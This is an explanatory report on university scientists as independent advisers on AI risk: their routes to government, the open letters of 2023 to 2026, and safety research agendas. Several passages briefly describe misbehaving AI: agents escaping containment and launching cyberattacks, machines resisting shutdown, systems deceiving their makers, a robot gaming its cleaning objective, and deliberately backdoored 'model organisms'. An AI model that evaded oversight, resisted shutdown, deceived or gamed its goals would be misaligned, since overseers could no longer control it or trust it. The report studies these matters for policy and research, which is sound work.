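# Academic researchers as independent expert voices on AI risk

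## Who speaks as an independent academic expert on AI risk, and how?

Since 2023, governments, legislatures and the United Nations have regularly asked university scientists for advice on the risks of artificial intelligence. Most of that advice concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots and AI agents. The most capable of these models at any given time are called frontier AI, and a handful of companies build them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars and add that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves. The people who understand a frontier model best therefore tend to work for the company that sells it.

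Legislators can and do ask those people whether such a model is dangerous, but the company has a financial interest in the answer. University scientists are the obvious alternative. Some of them developed the methods behind the models or taught the engineers who now build them, and in principle their salaries come from elsewhere. On 23 September 2026 the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for "true scientific independence from the companies" in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*.

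Governments also turn to independent academics because the evidence on AI risk is inconclusive. Bengio and his co-authors describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts before the evidence is firm may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. A UN scientific panel ran into the same difficulty in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Governments therefore rely on the judgement of whoever summarises the studies, so it matters a good deal who employs, appoints and funds that person.

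### The risks at issue

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. The first is malicious use, where people use AI for fraud, cyberattacks or making biological and chemical weapons. The second is malfunction, where a system causes unintended harm. Malfunctions range from invented facts and faulty code to loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The third group, which they call "systemic risks", covers the effects of widespread use on society, such as lost jobs and a weakening of people's ability to think for themselves. The term can be confusing because the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, uses it for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

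Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass casualties or worse, including human extinction. It can arise from misuse of AI or from loss of control over it. The evidence is much stronger for some AI risks than for others. Researchers have solid data on AI-generated fakes and software vulnerabilities. In one competition, for example, an AI agent found 77% of the flaws in real software. For dangers that depend on future capabilities, researchers rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical argument.

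Researchers disagree about which AI risks deserve the most attention. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticize the UN panel for emphasizing frontier AI and catastrophic risk while giving much less attention to the harms of existing systems. They observe that this emphasis matches the research agendas of some of the panel's best-known members. They object that the panel never explained how it chose what to emphasize, though they do not doubt those members' integrity.

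### Academic experts, and independence from whom

An academic expert is a scientist whose main post is at a university or public research institute, even if they also hold other posts or own company shares. Academic experts are not necessarily independent, meaning free from the interests they are there to judge, and calling them independent means little without saying from whom.

Most people take independence to mean independence from companies. University researchers can still receive salaries, shares, consulting fees or research grants from companies, and any of these can compromise that independence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that an article on AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had undisclosed ties to for-profit firms that future regulation might affect.

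Scientific advisers' independence from governments is an older concern. A ministry that appoints an expert can often dismiss them, and some governments can edit what their advisers write. Tucker and colleagues point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

Independence from funders overlaps with independence from companies and from states, since a funder may be either. It is a separate category because private foundations also pay for a lot of AI policy work, and some have firm views on AI. The UN panel's named funders are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology sector.

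Silvio Savarese, a member of that panel, has one kind of independence but lacks another. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page describes him as chief scientist of Salesforce, the business software company, and a professor of computer science at Stanford. Neither employer is a government, so he can criticise what states do with AI without putting his job at risk, but he can't criticise companies that sell AI without that risk. Tucker and colleagues are in roughly the reverse position. They work at a Swedish university, but EU grants support their laboratory, and co-author Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel they criticise. They disclose both facts, and neither shows that their argument is wrong.

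Official rules on independence differ, so an expert eligible for the UN's AI panel may be ineligible for the EU's. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest and excludes UN employees, but it does not exclude company staff. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke counts four of the UN panel's forty members with primary posts at big US technology firms. For the EU's AI Act panel, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) excludes anyone who works for an AI provider or has a contract with one that could affect their independence.

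### The people who recur

Three of the scientists who appear most often in these debates shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. They now disagree about AI risk. Yoshua Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safe AI. He chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, left Google in 2023 and has since warned publicly that people may lose control of AI. Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks such warnings are greatly exaggerated. His World Economic Forum profile lists him as founder and executive chairman of AMI Labs, an AI company.

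Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard AI textbook and has spent much of the past decade studying how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves. Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, is sceptical of both inflated claims for AI products and predictions of imminent catastrophe. Fei-Fei Li, of Stanford, created ImageNet, the image database used to train a generation of image-recognition systems. She also runs World Labs, a start-up that raised $1 billion in early 2026, according to Fortune's profile of her.

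Li and LeCun don't fit neatly into the definition of an academic expert, because each holds a professorship and heads a company, and one could argue about which post is the main one. Their company roles plainly call into question their independence from industry, though not their standing as scientists.

### Four routes to government

Academics reach governments by four main routes, which differ most in how much the scientist gets to decide.

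| Route | Who chooses the expert | What the expert controls | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony to a legislature | The committee holding the hearing | Their own statement and answers | The committee can pick the views it wants to hear |
| Signed statement | The organiser, who invites the first signatories | Whether to sign | A signature cannot express partial agreement |
| Scientific assessment | Governments nominate advisers; a chair leads the writers | The text, jointly with many others | It dates quickly and can blur disagreement |
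| Standing advisory body | The government or institution it serves | Opinions, and sometimes the choice of topic | The host controls appointments and access to information |

A scientist needs an invitation to testify before a US Senate committee, and committee staff often interview candidates beforehand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). Committees generally try to cover a range of views, but they may invite only witnesses who hold a particular one. Members of the minority party can insist on at least one day with witnesses they choose, though they rarely invoke that right formally because the two parties usually agree on the list. The committee also sets the order of witnesses and may schedule one academic to respond to another. Witnesses control the text of their testimony, which is normally due in writing at least a day ahead, and they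 usually deliver a shorter version aloud.

Russell had only a few minutes to cover a hard technical subject in his opening statement to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI reproduces on its *AI Regulation* page. He asked, "how do we maintain power, forever, over entities more powerful than ourselves?" He also put the cash value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. Leach (2026) points out in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* that Russell never explained to the senators where the figure came from.

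Leach studied six hearings on AI oversight that this subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Most of the witnesses came from technology companies, so academics were in the minority. She also found that senators tended to repeat claims without their caveats. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told them that AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems could not. At a later hearing, the subcommittee's chair listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses without that qualification. An academic's caveats could get lost in the same way. Leach is a critic of the industry and chose the passages herself, so her work is better evidence that senators drop caveats than of how often they do.

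Signed statements are much faster and can gather thousands of names. The organiser writes the text, decides whom to approach first and checks who has signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, for example, describes confirming signatories by email or personal contact. Each scientist decides only whether to sign.

Experts who sign an open letter may not agree with all of it. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports the views of early signatories of the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students, emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories. Almost none had signed with much hope that a pause would follow, and few said they agreed with all or even most of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer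 scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Many had signed to get the attention of regulators, developers or the public, and all of those interviewed thought the letter valuable.

The sample was small, and the people who answered may differ from those who did not. It still shows that counting signatures is a poor way to measure belief in a particular sentence, though it is a better way to measure how many experts want governments to pay attention, which is often what the organisers want.

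A scientific assessment, in which appointed experts summarise existing research for governments, gives academics far more room. The International AI Safety Report is the leading example for general-purpose AI. Governments launched it at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate an advisory panel, which gives technical feedback, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind comment on a draft. Bengio and his writing team then decide what to include, but they make no policy recommendations.

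The drawback is that this takes time. The 2026 edition came out in February, drew on evidence published before December 2025, and concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a loss-of-control risk. In September, Bengio told the Security Council that AI agents had escaped their containment and launched cyberattacks against instructions. Those incidents do not meet the report's definition of loss of control, which requires that nobody has a clear path to regaining it. Even so, a minister relying on the report in September would have been using evidence almost ten months old.

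Tucker and colleagues criticise the UN panel's report for presenting a consensus, with only a note that no member endorses every point, even though forty experts from different disciplines were bound to disagree. They also object that the panel warned against developers assessing the safety of their own systems, but then relied heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about AI's capabilities. An assessment can only summarise existing research, and companies produce much of it, so independent authors may still have to rely on company data.

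Standing advisory bodies have fixed members who serve for a term and can return to a subject as it changes. The UN panel is one of these, although its main product is an annual assessment. The EU's Scientific Panel is closer to enforcement, because its tasks include warning the AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, about systemic risks. The Commission chose the panel's 60 experts after an open call. They serve renewable two-year terms, and the Commission publishes each member's declaration of interests, which lists ties that could bias their advice. It can also dismiss members who break the rules on independence or confidentiality.

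Panel members can start work on a qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a general-purpose AI model, without waiting for a request, and a simple majority of the panel can send it. Getting a company's internal information is harder because the member leading the task needs the support of at least a third of the panel, and the AI Office may refuse the request after weighing it against the company's trade secrets. The panel is therefore well protected from the companies, but it depends on a government body for information only they hold.

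## What have scientists' public statements on AI risk said?

Five signed statements on AI risk have received most of the attention since 2023, all from campaigns led by non-profit organisations. The demands ranged from a six-month pause to a prohibition, and the only request in one statement was that governments treat the danger as a priority.

### The pause letter, March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to suspend "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every major developer, with governments imposing a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules,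 with outside experts auditing compliance. The signatories also asked policymakers for measures including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research.

The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". Nine days later, in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers suggested measuring this by the amount of computation used in training, but gave no threshold. They also said that the institute's staff had drafted the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits, and that everyone else first saw it when asked to sign.

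By 31 March the institute had counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories, and the total eventually reached 31,810. Some of the earliest signatures were fake, because somebody had shared the letter on social media before its release and people maliciously signed it in others' names. The institute then tightened its checks.

No company paused. Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who organised the letter for the institute, conceded a year later that developers had, if anything, sped up. In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) pointed to government activity during that year: President Biden's executive order on AI, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park, and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act. He did not claim that the letter had caused any of this, and it would be hard to show that it had. The European Commission had proposed the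 AI Act in 2021, and the success of ChatGPT was already pushing governments to act on AI.

Max Tegmark, who helped lead the campaign for a pause, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he never expected an immediate one. His main goal was to let people voice their worries without looking like Luddites, and he counted the Senate hearings that followed as a success. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) similarly concluded that the organisers had lost the argument over a pause but had helped to make deep fears about AI respectable. Reid Hoffman, whose company Inflection AI was building its own models, told Axios that the letter had damaged its authors' credibility with AI developers, whose cooperation they needed.

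Other signatories gave much the same account as Tegmark within weeks of signing, so his is hard to dismiss as hindsight. Some of the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed hoped to help the developers, who could not slow down alone without losing ground to competitors. Peter Reiner, of the University of British Columbia, thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Others were thinking of regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said that regulators would make a difference but a thousand signatures would not.

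Few of those interviewed shared the letter's focus on human extinction. Most worried more about misinformation, emotional dependence on chatbots, job losses or the concentration of power in a few companies. They agreed that development was moving too fast and that governments should not leave AI to the free market, but they disagreed about almost everything else. Among the signatories, Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not want OpenAI or anyone else to stop their work, provided that outsiders could inspect the training data and methods. James Koppel, a software specialist who also signed, thought nobody should build anything more powerful than GPT-4.

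### The extinction statement, May 2023

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence, 22-word statement on AI risk. Its signatories agreed that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement includes no policy proposal, probability estimate or date.

Hundreds of AI scientists and public figures signed it. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies then building the most capable models.

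The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives two reasons for its format. A short text was meant to make it easier for people to voice concerns about the most severe risks, which they had found hard to do. The organisers also wanted to create "common knowledge", so that privately worried experts could see how many of their colleagues were worried too. News coverage from the time, reproduced on the site techyes, adds that the organisers kept the statement short to avoid disagreement among the signatories. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, argued in the press release that governments should set up safeguards before a disaster, as they had failed to do for pandemics before COVID-19.

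Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023. Nobody has said what treating extinction risk as a global priority would involve, so a government can endorse the sentence without changing its policies. This makes it hard to judge whether governments have acted on it.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025

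Red lines for AI are limits that no developer or user may cross, whatever the benefit. On 22 September 2025, during the annual gathering of world leaders at the UN, campaigners asked governments to agree on international red lines and have them operating, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

i-HLS's *Global Initiative Calls for International Agreement on AI ‘Red Lines’ by 2026* names three coordinating bodies: the French centre CeSIA, which is separate from the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco; The Future Society, a non-profit; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley. More than 200 people and 70 organisations gave their support. According to CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026*, the people included former heads of state and several Nobel laureates, along with Hinton, Bengio, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba,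 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the actor Stephen Fry.

The demand had an exact deadline but named no red lines, leaving governments to choose them. A smaller group of scientists had already gone further on substance in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which put the burden on developers to demonstrate, by testing or mathematical proof, that their systems would not cross the lines.

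As of early December 2026, governments have no such agreement and will almost certainly miss the deadline. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres closed a summit on AI safety in Barbados by urging states to develop a multilateral framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That would give them until November 2027, well past the deadline, and a framework for managing risks need not contain any prohibitions.

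The nearest thing to a government response came on 22 September 2026, exactly a year after the launch, when the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Neither the United States nor China joined them (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia*, 2026). Companies in those two countries build most frontier models, so rules without them would have limited effect. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) gives little reason to expect a quick change. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically possible only after a crisis.

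More governments now talk about binding rules for frontier AI than in 2025. It is unclear how much of this is due to the campaigners' call, because several serious incidents with AI agents also happened in the meantime.

### The Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published another statement, a much shorter one that made a much stronger demand. Its signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once most scientists agreed that companies could build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported the project. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at essentially all intellectual work, and several leading companies have said they intend to build it.

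The institute's open letter had more than 700 prominent signatories at launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The public could also sign, and the total rose to over 50,000 within days and to 134,015 by August 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, Prince Harry, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

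No government has adopted the prohibition. The 21 countries that spoke out in September 2026 asked for testing, on the assumption that companies will keep building more capable systems.

The statement doesn't specify who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus, or how, and signatories have set their own standards. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, explained in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025) that he would accept superintelligence once the risk of everyone dying was very low, though not zero. This differs from the statement's requirement of scientific consensus, because scientists could agree that a project is safe enough while Mowshowitz still thought the remaining risk too high.

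### The statement on Anthropic, November 2026

The most recent of the five, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, is aimed at one company. The Center for AI Safety published it on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. Its central claim is that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better AI) while warning that it could escape human control. They also accuse the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. They call on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power", but do not say what investors, employees or lawmakers should do.

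The Turing Award winner Judea Pearl signed, as did Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, noted that the signatories rarely agree about AI. They include campaigners for a pause as well as Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible. Hendrycks said that "people in this coalition disagree on almost everything". Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, counted about 430 signatures by the evening of 19 November, and the centre's newsletter reported more than 1,000 by 24 November.

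There is evidence for the charge about safety pledges, though the charge does not apply to Anthropic alone. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had found the same retreat at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The reviewers gave Anthropic a C+, the highest grade any company received, but that grade is compatible with the verdict "not safe". The institute is not a neutral judge, since Tegmark and Aguirre both signed the November statement. The organisers say they singled out Anthropic because it presents itself as the safety-minded company.

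Anthropic also raised the idea of a pause itself on 4 June 2026, citing recursive self-improvement, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026). The article is scornful of both the company and the 2023 pause letter. Anthropic's critics object that it continues to build what it says is dangerous. A more sympathetic reader might say that no company can safely stop alone, as some signatories of the 2023 letter thought. The statement is less than three weeks old, so it is too early to say whether it has affected investors or anyone else.

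### Breadth against precision

Organisers of such statements must trade off how much a text commits its signatories to against how many people will sign it. Length seems to be part of the reason, since the pause letter made dozens of claims and many of its own signatories rejected some of them.

The 2023 extinction statement (22 words) and the 2025 call for a prohibition (30 words) differ mainly in how much they rule out. Someone who thinks reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority can favour a treaty, stricter testing, more safety research or even faster work by whichever company they consider most careful. Signing the call for a prohibition means rejecting that last option, on which the leading companies have built their strategies. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement, but none of them was among the prominent signatories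 of the 2025 statement when it came out.

The Future of Life Institute's stricter 2025 statement has more than 134,000 names, while the Center for AI Safety's milder 2023 statement started with hundreds. This difference mostly reflects whom each organiser invited, since the Center for AI Safety sought out experts and public figures and the Future of Life Institute invited everybody. Looking at which people signed the milder statement but not the stricter one is more informative. Hinton and Bengio signed both.

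Organisers can also be precise about one point and vague about another. The red-lines campaigners set a date but left the content open. The Anthropic statement named a company but did not specify a remedy, which was probably the only way to get both Verdon and the pause campaigners to sign. The superintelligence statement clearly calls for a prohibition but is vague about when it would end, which helps attract people who would never support a permanent ban.

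A legislator can turn a six-month pause or a prohibition into a bill, and everyone can see whether the measure was carried out. The extinction sentence was much harder to oppose, but it is too vague to put to a vote.

### What the names show about scientific opinion

Many people object that a list that includes Prince Harry and Steve Bannon alongside Geoffrey Hinton tells us little about what scientists think. They are right about the numbers. A petition includes only people who agree with it, and outsiders do not know how many researchers declined to sign or were never invited, so even a large total does not show what share of the field agrees. Estimating that share requires a survey, which also reaches people who disagree.

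The mixture of signatories also makes the scientific part of a list look bigger than it is. The website of the Anthropic statement names about ninety people. Roughly half hold or have held university posts, but only about ten of those work in computer science or AI. The others are mainly mathematicians, philosophers and lawyers. A Fields Medal is evidence of great ability, but it gives the winner no special authority on whether a company has weakened its safety policy.

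Celebrities signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI, but so did leading AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Yann LeCun did not sign it and disputes such warnings. Fear of extinction is therefore not limited to people outside the field, but the field's leaders are divided.

A signature is better evidence of belief when the statement is short and makes a single claim. A person who thought extinction from AI impossible would have had little reason to sign the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk, but Moshe Vardi signed the longer pause letter while disagreeing with nearly all of it. Executives' signatures are harder to interpret, because readers cannot tell from a signature alone whether a chief executive who warns that his product might end humanity is making an admission against his own interest or advertising the product's power. Critics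 accused the pause letter's signatories of this kind of hype in 2023, Axios reported.

The 2025 statement set two conditions for lifting the prohibition, scientific consensus and public support. Its famous non-scientist signatories, who range from Bannon to Rice, are some evidence of how widely the public shares the worry, but not of scientific consensus.

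## Which safety research have academics agreed is needed?

Academics have found it easier to agree on what researchers should study than on what governments should forbid. Since 2015, groups of them have drawn up several lists of the research needed to make AI safe. The lists overlap heavily, and all call for better ways to check how AI systems behave, to make them do what people intend and to keep control of them once they are in use. However, many of the same people wrote these lists, so the overlap is weaker evidence of what the whole field thinks than agreement between separate groups would be.

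### The 2015 letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". More than 70 researchers signed at the start, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They included Stuart Russell, all three co-founders of DeepMind and several other Google staff. The Future of Life Institute later counted over 8,000 signatures. Company researchers had little reason to refuse, since the letter did not call for a halt to any work.

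*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which first appeared in AI Magazine in 2015, sets out four technical research problems. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, and validity means making sure those requirements were the right ones. Security means keeping intruders from manipulating the system, and control means letting people correct it after it has started work.

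"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" describes validity as the problem of ensuring that a system that meets its formal requirements doesn't also behave in unwanted ways. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can also empty its container, it can dump the same dirt and clean it up again forever. It meets its requirement, but the requirement should have been a clean floor. A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". The proof doesn't guarantee good behaviour if φ is false or if ψ misdescribes what people want. Nobody can prove that ψ is a good description, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial".

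Russell and his co-authors also considered machines that outperform people at most intellectual tasks. Such a machine would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not finish its task once off. They wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist correction or shutdown. Researchers disagreed widely about how likely machines this capable were, but Russell and his co-authors argued that a more than negligible chance was enough to justify a modest investment. They compared the spending to home insurance, which people buy even though their house will probably not burn down.

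### A third of the budget

Eight years later, in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on big technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. The journal Science published the paper in May 2024. Its 25 authors included three Turing Award winners (Bengio, Hinton and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing), as well as Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Most worked at universities, but several disclosed company ties. For example, Jeff Clune advised Google DeepMind, and Anca Dragan joined it after the group had written the paper.

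"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" called for major tech companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. It cited an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. Publications are not a direct measure of spending, but a third would clearly have been a very large increase.

Bengio and colleagues' case for the money depends on their view that safety problems will not go away as models improve. Developers can make models more capable by training bigger ones with more computing power, but bigger models are also harder to understand and better at exploiting weaknesses in the tests. They added that testing can reveal a dangerous capability but can't reliably rule one out, because a model that fails in one setting may succeed in a slightly different one. They therefore wanted developers to have to demonstrate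 that their systems were safe.

No major company or government appears to have adopted the one-third target. It would be hard to enforce, because much of the work that makes a chatbot safer also makes it a better product, and a company could meet much of the target by relabelling existing work as safety research. In later research agendas, many of the same scientists ask for more money without naming a share.

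### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four of the Science authors, Yao, Bengio, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, also founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), private meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists write a joint statement. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings so far.

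| Meeting | Main points of the statement |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Countries should coordinate on safety research and governance; developers should spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines: no AI should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive its makers about these abilities |
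| Venice, September 2024 | Countries should prepare jointly for AI emergencies, make developers show that their systems are safe, and fund independent research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems have begun to deceive people and may escape their control; developers should give safety assurances and countries should agree red lines they can verify |
| London, 2026 | Countries should work together to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

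The Venice meeting was about how to enforce the Beijing red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Rival countries that do not trust each other can both want research on verification, meaning ways for one country to check another's claims about its AI without seeing its secrets.

Futurism's *Loss of human control or malicious use of these AI systems* criticized the Venice statement as vague about what the risks were and how they would come about. The London signatories made a much more specific prediction, which can be checked by mid-2027. They said that within a year people with very little technical skill would have some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states have now.

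It is harder to tell whether the meetings have changed policy. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, credits unofficial dialogues like these with informing later official negotiations. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares them to the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War and which it considers influential in several arms control treaties. The United States and China have signed no such treaty on AI. Still, it is useful to know that senior scientists in both countries can agree on a text, though those at Chinese state universities may be less free than their Western colleagues to criticise their government.

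### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus is the most detailed list of technical research that scientists from rival countries and companies have agreed on. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 to discuss it.

A planning committee of eight, all from universities or academic institutes, drafted *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) based on the International AI Safety Report and thirteen other documents, including the Science paper and research agendas from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They sent the draft to every participant, took comments in writing and in person, and revised it several times. The paper describes the result as points of "broad consensus" and reports no vote.

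The document lists its participants but doesn't explain how they were chosen. They include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, officials from the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes, and researchers from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Six of the eight committee members were also authors of the Science paper, so agreement between the two documents is to be expected.

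Companies and countries that compete on AI could agree because the committee looked for safety research that rivals would gain from sharing. Tegmark and colleagues give the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information. An AI company might want its competitors to know about a serious accident, since an accident anywhere can turn the public against all of them. Some safety research is harder to share. A new way of drawing dangerous abilities out of a model would help testers, but also anyone who wanted to use those abilities.

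The list has three parts. Risk assessment means measuring how likely and how severe a harm is. Development means building systems that behave as intended, and the committee reused the 2015 distinction between building the system right and building the right system. Control means monitoring a system in use and stepping in when it goes wrong. The committee left out research on AI policy, which the 2015 paper had included along with economics and law, but said that technical work alone would not be enough.

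One item under risk assessment is the uplift study, which measures how much an AI model helps people do something harmful. Researchers give one group of volunteers the model and another group only ordinary tools such as a search engine, and ask both to do the same task, such as planning a biological attack on paper. If the first group does much better, the model provides uplift. Testing the model alone can't show this, because a model may answer questions about pathogens well and still be of little help to a novice. Uplift studies are slow, though, and their results apply only to the models and volunteers studied.

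Another item is a secure way for outsiders to test a company's model. The company fears that the testers will leak or steal the model, and the testers fear that the company will train the model on their questions so that it passes. The committee wants a "double-blind" set-up in which the testers cannot copy the model's parameters and the company cannot see which tests they run. The committee thinks known methods make this possible, but someone still has to build the set-up and decide how much access each kind of test requires.

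A third item, under development, is research on "model organisms". Medical researchers give mice a disease to test treatments, and safety researchers can similarly build a flaw into a small AI model on purpose. For example, they can train a model to behave badly only after it sees a secret trigger phrase. A second team then tries to find the flaw using the methods companies rely on. If they fail, those methods probably can't be trusted to find real flaws either. Success is less informative, since accidental flaws may be harder to find than deliberate ones.

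The participants did not have to agree on how dangerous AI is. The committee reported that some experts think loss of control is implausible while others think it likely, and gave this disagreement as a reason for more research on estimating the risk.

### The 2026 revision

Singapore held a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, with more than 100 people from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) added a fourth part to the list, societal resilience, meaning research on how society can withstand and recover from AI misuse and accidents. The 2025 list covered this in a short passage at the end of the part on control. It became a separate part because incidents had multiplied despite efforts to prevent them.

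They also gave more weight to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They estimated that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Another new priority was testing models that can detect when they are being tested. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

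The steering committee grew to fourteen members and was no longer purely academic. It now included an official from Singapore's technology regulator and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by the leading AI companies.

Casper and Mindermann wrote that investment in AI capabilities still outpaced safety work, but conceded that companies could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. For example, they consider the science of blocking sexual abuse material fairly mature and see getting companies to adopt it as the main problem. Preventing such incidents requires rules or incentives, and more research would do little to help.

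### A survey that ranks the research

Neither version of the Singapore list ranks the research by importance across the field. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to do this by asking researchers to score 105 areas of technical safety research. They invited 515 people and 53 answered, about half of them academics.

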